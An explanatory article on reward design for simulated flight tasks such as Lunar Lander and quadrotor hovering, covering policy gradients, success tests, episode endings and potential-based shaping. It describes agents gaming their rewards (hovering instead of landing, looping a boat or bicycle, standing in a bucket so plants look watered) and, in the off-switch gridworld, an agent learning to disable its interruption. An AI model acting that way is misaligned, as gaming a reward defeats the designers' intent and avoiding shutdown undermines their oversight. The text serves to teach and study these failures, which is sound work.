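# Specifying rewards and checking learned goals in simple simulated control tasks such as flight

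## How an agent learns to fly in a simulator by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a score. An image classifier gets the correct answer with every training example, but a reinforcement learner gets only the score, sometimes long after the action that earned it. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the score. For a simulated aircraft, this rule is often a few lines of code, and it may not express what its writer wanted.

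Training usually starts in a simulator, a program that computes how the craft moves from one instant to the next. An untrained agent crashes, and as Bista notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody can let a real drone crash thousands of times.

In a simple landing task, a craft has to come down on a pad in a two-dimensional world. The agent is the program that controls the engines, and the environment is everything else, including the craft's body, gravity and the ground. At each time step the agent receives the state, a short list of numbers such as height and speed, and chooses an action, such as firing the main engine. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a reward, which is a single number for that step. In *Learning to Fly* (2021), Panerati, Zheng and colleagues, who built a widely used drone simulator, compare this exchange to the feedback loop in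 control engineering, where a controller sends a signal to a machine and reads a measurement back. Unlike an ordinary controller, the agent starts out knowing nothing about flying.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, whose output depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called parameters. Learning means changing these parameters. An episode is one attempt, from the starting state to a landing, a crash or a time limit.

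A high reward at the next step is not yet success, since a craft may have to slow down now in order to land later. Training therefore aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a small change in it can greatly change how much a distant reward adds to the return. Two agents that get the same reward for landing can therefore face rather different problems if their discount factors differ. Suppose a landing earns 100 points and is 300 steps away. It adds about 5 points to the return at the start of the flight if γ = 0.99, but about 74 if γ = 0.999.

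### Landing and hovering

The landing task is available as Lunar Lander, a standard program in the free software library Gymnasium. The agent observes eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its speed in each direction, its angle, its rate of rotation, and a 0 or 1 for each of its two legs to show whether that leg touches the ground. At each step, the agent can do nothing or fire one of three engines: the main engine, the left orientation engine or the right orientation engine. The engines are either on or off because, according to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, full throttle or none is the best choice under Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of control theory. Another version has adjustable throttle. Each episode begins with the craft at the top centre of the screen, where it gets a random push. The episode ends when the body of the craft hits the ground, when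 the craft leaves the screen or comes to rest, or after 1,000 steps. The reward combines terms for distance, speed, tilt, leg contact and engine use with a large final bonus or penalty. An episode counts as solved if its undiscounted rewards add up to at least 200.

Hovering takes place in three dimensions and leaves less room for error. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (Tayal, 2026) sets the task for a simulated Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone with four rotors. The agent observes twelve numbers (three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation) and sets the speeds of the four motors. A quadrotor has no sideways engine, so to move left it must tilt left, which reduces lift unless the motors speed up at the same time. The rotors of this model can lift 2.25 times the drone's weight, and thrust grows with the square of motor speed, so the drone hovers when all four motors turn at two thirds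 of their top speed. Any lasting imbalance between the motors tips it over. The agent should keep the drone level, one metre above the origin, for ten seconds, or 480 decisions at Tayal's usual rate of 48 a second. The episode ends early if the drone drops below ground level, rolls or pitches past 90 degrees, or climbs above three metres.

How much an agent must learn about flying depends on the actions the designer gives it. *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025) gives the agent twelve kinds of reading and has it set four rotor speeds. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the agent instead commands total thrust and three torques, and flies to a goal point that changes from episode to episode. In one task in the quadrotor simulator *Flightmare* (Song, Naji and colleagues,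 2020), the agent commands thrust and three rates of rotation, which a conventional controller converts into commands for each motor. A finding about hovering in one of these set-ups may not hold in another.

Neither task needs machine learning. Gymnasium comes with a hand-written routine that lands the craft, and Tayal supplies a conventional controller that hovers. Researchers use the tasks because experiments on them need little computing time. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) trained agents on Lunar Lander in under two hours on an ordinary processor, when a single Atari video game, the usual benchmark, took about five days on a specialised graphics processor. Short runs make it practical to repeat an experiment many times. Repetition matters because the starting push and the agent's choices of action are partly random, so two runs with the same reward can end in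 different policies. Obando-Ceron and Castro first ran ten independent trials of each method on their small tasks, but the confidence intervals were too wide to support any conclusion, so they increased the number to a hundred. A single agent trained after a change to the reward may therefore not show the change's typical effect.

Simulated flight is also fast. With 150 quadrotors in parallel, Song and colleagues computed over 200,000 steps a second on a laptop. They report about 2 million steps a minute when a neural network chooses the actions. At that rate, the 25 million steps of practice they used for each task would take less than 15 minutes, not counting the time spent learning from them. Tayal's version for graphics processors runs 4,096 copies of the drone at once by default.

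A simulator is also useful for studying rewards because the experimenter can read the craft's exact position, speed and contacts at every step, even if the agent does not observe them. The experimenter can therefore write a second test, such as whether the craft is standing still on the pad, and apply it to every episode without using it for training. The experimenter can also strengthen the wind or weaken gravity, each of which takes one setting in Lunar Lander, and fly the same policy again.

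The agent learns from the simulator's code, which can differ from real flight and from published descriptions of the task. Tayal's fast version leaves out air drag and the extra lift near the ground. Gymnasium's documentation lists a bug in Lunar Lander that shifts the side thrusters' position on the body as the craft turns, so the same burst twists it differently at different angles. Obando-Ceron and Castro describe a lander that plummets when its fuel runs out, but Gymnasium's lander has infinite fuel.

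### One policy-gradient update, step by step

In each state, the policy network computes a score for each of the four actions. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four. The agent then draws its action at random with those probabilities. (For motor speeds, which vary continuously, the network typically gives the centre and width of a bell curve, and the agent draws from that.) This random draw is the "trial" in trial and error, since without it the agent would never find out what a different action leads to in the same state.

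Write θ for the parameters of the network and J(θ) for the average return that the policy earns. Learning should move θ in the direction in which J rises fastest, the gradient ∇J. The obstacle is that J depends on the physics of the simulator, which the agent does not know. The Harvard lecture notes *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods* show the way round it. Let p be the probability of a whole episode and R its return. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns the gradient of an average into another average, one that the agent can estimate simply by flying some episodes:

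∇J = average of [ R × ∇log p ]

Now take p apart. It is a product: the probability of the starting state and then, for every step, the policy's probability of the action times the probability that the physics leads to the next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain θ. The gradient of all the others is zero. The physics drops out, and what remains is

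∇J = average of [ R × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. An update along this gradient pushes on the probability of every action in an episode, and the return sets the direction and strength of the push. The reward enters only as a number. Nobody has to differentiate it or supply the reasons behind it, so any piece of code that outputs a number will do.

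In a made-up example, the craft flies three episodes. It tumbles and crashes in the first, for a return of −180, crashes close to the pad in the second, for −60, and lands in the third, for 120. The mean return is −40, and subtracting it from each return gives advantages of −140, −20 and +160. An advantage measures how much better or worse an episode went than the current policy's average.

To see how an advantage changes an action's score, suppose the agent picks one of four actions that each have a probability of 25 per cent in some state, and that the four scores in that state are the adjustable parameters. (In a real network, many states share parameters, so the calculation is more complicated.) The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.75 for the score of the chosen action and −0.25 for each of the others. With a learning rate of 0.003, and dividing by three because the update averages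 over three episodes, an advantage of +160 adds 0.003 × 160 × 0.75 / 3 = 0.12 to the chosen action's score and subtracts 0.04 from each of the others.

| Episode | Return | Advantage | Probability of the chosen action, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbles and crashes | −180 | −140 | 25% → 22.5% |
| Crashes near the pad | −60 | −20 | 25% → 24.6% |
| Lands | 120 | +160 | 25% → 28.1% |

The agent then discards the three episodes, flies new ones with the changed policy and repeats the calculation, perhaps thousands of times.

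Subtracting the mean looks like a detail, but it does a good deal of work. Suppose the designer had added 200 points to every episode, so that the returns were 20, 140 and 320. Without the subtraction, the update would push up the actions of all three episodes, crashes included, and the landing would gain only because its push is the strongest. With the subtraction, the advantages are again −140, −20 and +160. The course notes *14 Policy Gradient Methods* give the general rule: such a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without altering its expected value. (The mean of the same three returns bends the rule slightly, because each episode helps to set its own baseline. The expected step comes out a third shorter, in the same direction.)

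The method makes every action of the third episode more likely, including any pointless burst of the side engine on the way down. Crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it helps somewhat. Averaging over many episodes also helps, because pointless bursts turn up in bad flights as often as in good ones, so their effects roughly cancel. *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods* applies the method to balancing a pole on a cart and finds that averaging over a batch of episodes is crucial for stable learning. The advantage also depends on the batch average. The actions in the near miss at −60 become less likely here, but they would become more likely in a batch that averaged −100. Early in training, the agent can therefore learn from crashes that score above the average.

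Most methods in practical use refine this scheme or replace parts of it. A critic is a second network that estimates the expected return from each state, and this estimate serves as the baseline for actions taken in that state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Song and colleagues used for their quadrotors, limits how much an update can improve its objective by moving the action probabilities away from those of the policy that collected the episodes. A deep Q-network, the starting point of Obando-Ceron and Castro's experiments, estimates the return that follows each action in each state, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

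### The intended task, the reward and the behaviour

The intended task is what the designer wants, such as a craft standing upright and undamaged on the pad. The proxy reward is a formula that the designer hopes will stand in for that task. The behaviour is whatever the updates have made likely. All the methods above link the behaviour to the reward only through the states that the agent visited in training, and the intended task is not part of the calculation. The formulas in common use do not match the task exactly either. In Lunar Lander, for example, the final bonus goes to any craft that comes to rest, on or off the pad, although other terms favour the pad.

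An agent can get a high proxy reward by behaviour that fails the intended task, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. Bista describes such behaviour as mathematically optimal but practically wrong. Suppose a designer gives a craft 1 point for every step it spends upright within a metre of the pad, to encourage it to approach, and 100 points for touching down, which ends the episode. A craft that comes within a metre at step 150 and lands at step 200 earns 50 + 100 = 150 points. A craft that arrives at the same step but hovers just above the pad until the limit of 1,000 steps earns 850. If training goes well, the agent therefore learns to hover instead of landing, with a high return and no error in the learning algorithm.

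Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions, by an agent whose training reward was correct. Again the example is invented. This time the designer pays only for standing on the pad and includes the pad's position among the numbers the agent observes. But in every training episode the pad lies in the middle of the screen. "Fly to the pad" and "fly to the middle" then earn exactly the same return, so nothing in the rewards separates them, and which of the two the network ends up with depends on accidents of how it learns. Move the pad to the left, and the craft may descend smoothly and settle in the middle, on bare ground. Had it tumbled and crashed, that would be an ordinary lack of skill. Here the flying is fine and the destination is wrong. (If the agent could not observe the pad's position at all, the fault would lie in its instruments.)

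These faults need different tests. The hovering craft scores well on the reward as written, and more training will only make it hover more steadily, but checking whether it stands on the pad reveals the fault even under its training conditions. The craft that fails when the pad is moved passes that check throughout training. Both the check and the reward would show its failure on the first flight to the new position, but only if someone thought to move the pad.

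## Stating the task, the measure of success and the end of an episode

"Land safely" is not yet something a program can check. The designer first has to write a success measure, a test of the intended task that each finished episode passes or fails. For a landing, the test is a list of limits on the craft's state at touchdown. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, use six limits for a craft in a two-dimensional simulator, where a star marks the value the designer wants:

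- position: |x − x*| ≤ 0.20
- vertical speed: |v_z| ≤ 0.15
- horizontal speed: |v_x − v_x*| ≤ 0.15
- pitch angle: |θ| ≤ 0.10
- contact of the left leg: c_left ≥ 0.50
- contact of the right leg: c_right ≥ 0.50

A safe landing has to meet all six limits in the same episode, so separate pass rates can be misleading. A craft that meets each limit in 95 per cent of its flights may land safely in anywhere from 70 to 95 per cent of them, depending on how often the failures occur in the same flight.

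Leaving a limit out of the test for success can matter more than setting one too loosely. In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*, Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) judged a simulated rocket by its distance from the pad and its vertical and horizontal speed. The policy passed in 96.656 per cent of 100,000 test flights. But they set no limit on tilt, and one of the "successful" rockets touched down at 50.71 degrees from vertical. Chowdhury and Joshi warn against reading their figure as a rate of upright landings and do not estimate that rate. The 95th percentile of tilt among the successes was 10.149 degrees, so at least one success in twenty would fail a ten-degree limit, and the pass rate would drop to 91.8 per cent at most.

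The same example shows why a success measure should stay out of training. Chowdhury and Joshi's success test also triggered the landing bonus, and a rocket tilted at 50 degrees lost some of that bonus but still collected 20 to 30 of a possible 55 points. Because the test and the reward both accepted tilted landings, the success rate alone could not have revealed the fault. It was discovered because Chowdhury and Joshi recorded tilt separately. A designer can still give a bonus for meeting the limits, but then needs another test that is not part of the reward.

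Jiang and Yang froze their policies before testing them, and tested them on new flights. One learner, trained with PPO, landed safely in 89.8 per cent of test flights after 2 million training steps, 78.9 per cent after 4 million and 95.7 per cent after 10 million, while its reward generally rose. The last figure is just above the 95 per cent they required. But with at most 100 test flights per policy, they put the probability that the true rate exceeded 95 per cent at only 57 per cent. (Picking the best of ten policies by their success rates also favours lucky ones, so the winner needs fresh flights too.)

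A success rate also depends on where the flights start and what the weather is like. The lunar lander in *DreamLander* (2026) starts 130 to 150 metres up and within 20 metres of the target along each horizontal axis. It has to meet stricter limits on position and speed than those of the Apollo missions. Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket passed in 98.84 per cent of calm flights but in 88.07 per cent of flights in the worst fifth of the weather scale.

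### A performance function hidden from the agent

In the experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In each world, the agent receives rewards from a function R but is judged by a separate performance function R*, whose values it never receives. Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical and the agent still does badly.

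Two of the worlds deal with a problem called reward gaming. In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise round a track, and it earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. R* counts its net clockwise progress. The agent can earn as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile as by sailing laps, so R doesn't favour laps. In the tomato world, the agent should water tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. R counts the plants that look watered to the agent, while R* counts those that are actually watered. An agent standing in the cell with the bucket sees every plant as watered.

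Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time in each world: A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, and Rainbow, an extension of the deep Q-network. They trained each agent for a million steps with each of 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to collect high reward in both worlds but did poorly on R*, because they moved back and forth on the boat track and stood in the bucket in the other world.

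Leike and colleagues answer the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by R*, a function it never sees. They grant that the agents had no mechanism for doing better, but argue that designers of real systems will face the same mismatch. Giving an agent access to R* during training "would not constitute progress", they say, since each R* is an ad hoc formula for one small world. A real task has no such formula, because the designer's wishes exist only implicitly. The six landing limits approximate those wishes, so they can leave something out.

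In one of the robustness worlds, the agent crosses a lava lake by a bridge, and the test version moves the bridge by one cell. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, but in the test Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Here the failure showed in the reward itself, as it would for the craft whose pad has moved.

### Rewarding success and nothing else

The most direct reward pays 1 point when an episode passes the success test and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the average return equals the probability of success, so this sparse reward matches the test, including its gaps. With discounting, the return also depends on how soon the agent succeeds. If γ = 0.99, a policy that lands successfully in 95 per cent of episodes, at step 100, has an average return of 0.35, while one that does so in 99 per cent of episodes, at step 300, has an average return of 0.05.

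Such a reward is hard to learn from because an untrained agent acts at random, and random engine bursts almost never produce a gentle touchdown on a pad. In *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, Gaudet and Linares (2019) trained landers for Mars and asteroids, and concluded that an agent rewarded only for a soft landing on target would not receive the reward in any realistic number of episodes. If random actions landed the craft once in a million episodes, to use an invented figure, ten thousand episodes would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a landing. Without a landing, every return would be 0, and so would the mean return and every advantage. The policy-gradient update would then be exactly zero, and the agent would not improve.

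Raising the bonus does not help an agent that never receives it. Even if the agent does receive it, a bonus of 500 points at step 300 is worth only about 24.5 at the start of the flight if γ = 0.99. If the penalty for firing the main engine is 0.3 points a step, as in Lunar Lander, the discounted penalty for firing it throughout those 300 steps would be 28.5, more than the discounted landing bonus. A discount factor closer to 1 would shrink the bonus less, but the agent would still have to land by chance first. Chowdhury and Joshi's reward has a milder form of the same problem. Their γ is 0.995 and a successful flight takes about 520 decisions on average, so the basic bonus of 40 points is worth about 3 at the start.

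Designers therefore usually keep a bonus for success and add smaller rewards along the way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing* (2018), the lander gets a bonus only if its final position, velocity, attitude and rotation are all within limits. It also gets rewards throughout the descent for following a target velocity.

### What the end of an episode is worth

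The rules that end an episode are as much a part of the specification as the reward is, because ending an episode cuts off every reward that would have followed. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, to encourage a quick landing, a crash gives −50, and γ = 0.99. Endless flight then has a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, while crashing at once has a return of −50, so the specification makes crashing a better choice than flying forever.

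More generally, if an episode ends after n steps with a final reward F, its return is

G = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿF = −100 + γⁿ(100 + F)

so any ending with F above −100 beats endless flight. With a landing bonus of 500, the sums come out as follows.

| What the craft does | Return |
|---|---|
| Flies on for ever | −100 |
| Crashes at once | −50 |
| Crashes after 100 steps | −81.7 |
| Lands after 200 steps | −19.6 |
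| Lands after 300 steps | −70.6 |

A craft close to the ground that needs 300 steps to land on the pad would earn more reward by crashing, even if the agent had learned to land perfectly. Landing earns more than crashing only if it happens within 247 steps. Early in training the agent cannot land at all, and a quick crash may be the best outcome it has found.

A crash penalty of 200 removes the incentive to crash, since F is then below −100. But a heavy penalty can also discourage the agent from trying to land. Suppose the agent succeeds in a fraction q of its attempts. Trying to land earns more than endless flight only if 500q − 200(1 − q) is greater than −100, which requires q to exceed one in seven. With a penalty of 1,000, q must exceed 60 per cent. An agent that still crashes half the time would then earn more by staying in the air, where it gets no practice at landing.

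The sum has to include every per-step penalty. In Chowdhury and Joshi's final training stage, the time penalty is 0.015 points a step, which adds up to 3 points over an endless flight. A crash loses at least 15, so the time penalty alone would not make crashing worthwhile. However, their reward also deducts points for being low and off the pad, up to 0.36 a step at ground level, or 72 if the craft stayed there for ever. A slow touchdown at the same spot loses about 18. A craft that could fly back to the pad would still score better by doing so, but one that strong wind held away would score better by coming down where it was. Most of the policy's failed touchdowns (2,677 of 3,237) broke only the position limit, which fits this incentive. But the wind may simply have blown those craft off course, so the count does not settle whether the incentive played a part.

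A survival bonus reverses the signs. At +1 point a step, endless flight is worth +100, so landing, which ends the episode, is better only if its bonus exceeds 100. Otherwise the craft scores more by staying in the air, like the one in the earlier example that hovered just above its pad. The same survival bonus would suit Tayal's hovering drone, because ending early in that task always means failure.

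A time limit caps the total penalty for waiting. With a reward of −1 per step, a limit of 50 steps reduces that penalty to 39.5 points, so waiting scores better than a crash at −50, though 50 steps may be too few to land in. A limit of 1,000 steps changes almost nothing, because the discount factor γ has already shrunk the later penalties to near zero. If the learning program treats the limit as a true ending, it counts no further penalties for a craft still in mid-air at step 1,000. It can instead add the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

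Leike and colleagues describe the same incentive in agents that can be switched off. If shutdown gives a return of 0, the agent gains by avoiding it when the remaining reward is positive and by seeking it when that reward is negative. In their off-switch world, a tile in a corridor has a 50 per cent chance of trapping the agent until the episode ends, with a reward of −1 per step. A button on a longer route disables the tile. The A2C agent learned to take the detour and press the button, while the interruptions did not affect the Rainbow agent.

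Rules for ending an episode can also prevent behaviour that the reward would otherwise allow. For example, a simulated walker learned to move on its hips once its trainers removed such a rule.

### Can a single reward express every task?

So far the designer's difficulty has been finding the right numbers, but for some tasks no right numbers may exist. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

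In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They considered three meanings of "task": a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent can take. For each meaning, they proved that there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

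Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose each action in exactly one state. Put into a landing craft, the task might be to test both side engines by firing one at the first step and the other at the second, in either order. Let the state be only the number of the step. The designer can then choose four rewards: a for firing left first, b for firing right first, c for firing left second and d for firing right second. The returns are

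- left, then right: a + γd
- right, then left: b + γc
- left both times: a + γc
- right both times: b + γd

The first two returns add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the last two. For both acceptable sequences to have higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first total would have to be larger than the second. The totals are always equal, so no choice of a, b, c and d captures the task.

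The designer can solve this problem by having the state also record which engine fired first, then giving 1 point at the second step for firing the other one. Abel and colleagues' result therefore concerns a task together with a description of the state, and a designer who controls the description can avoid the limitation by changing it.

Such tasks are not rare, at least in tiny worlds. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. They give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, and solves linear inequalities for rewards under which the acceptable policies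 do better. It needs a finite world with known dynamics, so it does not apply directly to a flight simulator with continuous positions and speeds. They also prove a result that is closer to flight practice. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and yet have no single reward that works in all of them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent it if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. (Their discount factor may vary from one step to the next.) Four of the axioms come from the classical theory of expected utility:

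- Completeness: the designer can rank any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: if A ranks above B, it still does after the designer mixes each with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if A ranks above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom removes that dependence by requiring that adding the same first step to two histories only multiplies the difference in their value by the discount factor. The engine test breaks this axiom because the right engine is better after a left burst and the left engine is better after a right burst.

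The six landing limits cause no problem here, because a reward of 1 for meeting them represents the probability of success. Also requiring the aircraft to use as little fuel as possible, while keeping the risk of a crash at or below 1 per cent, is a small and natural addition, but it does cause a problem. Suppose a slow descent carries no risk and a fast one saves fuel at a risk of 2 per cent. The slow descent ranks higher, because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the aircraft makes the chosen descent or a third flight that carries no risk. The fast option's total risk falls to 1 per cent, which is within the limit, so it now ranks higher because it saves fuel. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form to show that goals with such constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

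Some critics object to the axioms themselves. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals that rule out incomparable and incommensurable values. For example, a designer who finds no exchange rate between fuel and human injury could not encode that goal.

Several rewards together can express tasks that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of rewards that characterises it. For the engine test, one reward could count left bursts and the other right bursts, and the designer would require a minimum of each. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of Lunar Lander, returns four rewards at each step: one for the landing or crash, one for shaping and one for the fuel used by each type of engine. But the policy-gradient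 update described earlier needs a single return per episode, so a designer who uses it here must first decide how to combine the four rewards.

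## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the task

A shaping reward is a smaller reward that a designer adds at intermediate steps so that the agent can start learning before it first succeeds. But the agent maximises its total reward, so adding shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

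Suppose, for example, that the agent gets 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides the bicycle in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap and about 60 metres further away during the other half. Each lap therefore earns about 60 points and ends where it began. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, so without discounting, 17 laps earn more than arriving. Discounting favours the straight ride, which earns points faster, but an agent that can barely balance may well discover the circle first. The boat race described earlier has the same fault, since the boat loses nothing when it moves back off the arrow tile.

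### Charging for lost progress

If the bicycle also lost a point for each metre of retreat, a full lap would earn nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the original reward,

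F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

To prove it, add up the shaping rewards over an episode. With three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle comes in once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same power of γ, so it cancels. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaped return G′ is therefore

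G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

where G is the original return. The agent does not choose its starting state, so its behaviour has no effect on Φ(s₀). Every policy loses the same amount, and the policy that had the highest average return before still has it. (If an episode never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and takes the last term with it, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials have a limit.)

The proof of the theorem that Klassen presents uses the best return the agent can still get after each action, rather than the returns of whole episodes. Klassen adds that the shift by Φ(s₀) applies to bad policies as well as the best one. A policy that falls 5 points short of the best average return in the shaped task therefore also falls 5 points short in the original task. In practice this matters more than the theorem, because training rarely finds the best policy.

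In one of Klassen's examples, a bicycle moves along a chain of four places that leads to a goal. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting, so a step forward and a step back together lose 2 points. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, the pair earns 1 point, and going back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still adds 3 points, but a step back subtracts 3, so the pair again loses 2 points.

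### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof requires the final potential to be zero. Suppose a designer forgets this condition and sets Φ between 0 and 100 according to how close the craft is to the pad. The original reward is −20 for a crash and 0 for staying in the air. A craft that crashes beside the pad at step 100, where Φ = 90, gets −20 × 0.99⁹⁹ = −7.4 from the original reward and keeps 90 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 32.9 from the potential. A craft that stays in the air forever gets neither, and both lose the same Φ(s₀). The crash therefore scores lower than endless flight under the original reward but higher under the shaped reward.

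Setting the final potential to zero removes the 32.9 points. The shaping reward for the last step is then minus the potential of the state before that step, so the craft loses the shaping reward it collected on the way to the pad. This happens even if it lands perfectly, because the shaping reward is only there to guide the agent. The landing bonus in the original reward has to make landing worthwhile.

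If the learning program treats a time limit as a true ending, the potential must also be zero when time runs out, wherever the craft is. If the program adds the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed, the designer should leave the potential as it is, because that estimate already includes the loss of that potential.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer assumes more about the task.

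A difference of potentials adds the same total reward to any two routes of equal length between the same two states. Another shaping reward might add 5 points to one route and 3 to the other. An agent that maximises the shaped reward would then take the first route in a task where the second is better by 1 point, but would still take the second in a task where it is better by 10.

A designer who knows the task can therefore safely use some rewards of other forms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A bigger bonus for landing, for example, does no harm in a task where landing is already the best outcome from every state. Many flight rewards rely on this freedom. The planetary lander is rewarded throughout its descent for how closely its current velocity matches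 a target, and these rewards need not cancel over an episode. The theorem does not cover them, so the lander's designers have to check in some other way that landing still scores best.

### The delivery drone that hovered

In a small game with a delivery drone, the outcome depended on whether the reward was for being somewhere or for getting there. The game comes from a 2025 tutorial in the online magazine Towards Data Science, which Data Party THU reposted as *Can a Drone Learn to Land Itself?* Provenance Brief's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a sequel on actor-critic training. The drone flies in two dimensions and has to land on a platform. To succeed, it must be at the right height, within 0.0625 units of the platform's centre, moving slower than 0.3 and tilted by less than 20 degrees.

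One version of the reward gave the drone up to 25 points at every step for being slow and stable near the platform, as it would be just before landing. Within 50 training episodes, the drone had learned to hover there instead of landing.

If γ = 0.99, a drone that collected the full 25 points at every step forever would have a return of 25/(1 − 0.99) = 2,500. A later published version of the reward gives 500 points for a landing, plus the remaining fuel. The comparison is only illustrative because the numbers come from different versions of the reward, real episodes end, and a drone will not get the full 25 points at every step. Still, the gap is wide, and at the full rate 23 steps of hovering are worth more than an immediate bonus of 500 points.

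The fix is to reward changes in state instead of the state itself. A drone then earns reward for getting closer, slowing down or straightening up, but not for hovering in place. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction for locomotion, between direct shaping, which gives the agent the value of the potential function Φ at each step, and potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ.

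The following table applies both to the drone, with the score of up to 25 points as the potential. It assumes that the drone starts with a potential of zero, has the full score of 25 from the first step on, and gets 500 for landing with no fuel left.

| What the drone does | Return if the score is the reward | Return if the score is the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Lands at step 2 | 520 | 495 |
| Hovers, then lands at step 51 | 1,290 | 302.5 |
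| Hovers for ever | 2,500 | 0 |

In the last row, the drone earns 24.75 points on arrival and then loses 0.25 at every step, which adds up to exactly zero. In the first two rows, the return is just the discounted landing bonus.

Rewarding changes is not enough, since the bicycle was also rewarded for a change. The designer must also penalize the drone for drifting away, speeding up or tipping over, at the same rate as the opposite changes are rewarded. Otherwise the drone could repeatedly back off and return, collecting the reward for approaching each time. Data Party THU's article also mentions that the drone still hovered occasionally. A potential removes the reward for hovering, but it does not teach a drone to land, and a drone that would probably crash while landing may still get more reward by staying up.

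### Lunar Lander's reward

Lunar Lander comes close to satisfying the theorem. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, split the controls of this lander between two players and set out its reward in terms of a potential. With the environment's normal engine costs, the reward for a step is

R = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − 0.3m − 0.03k

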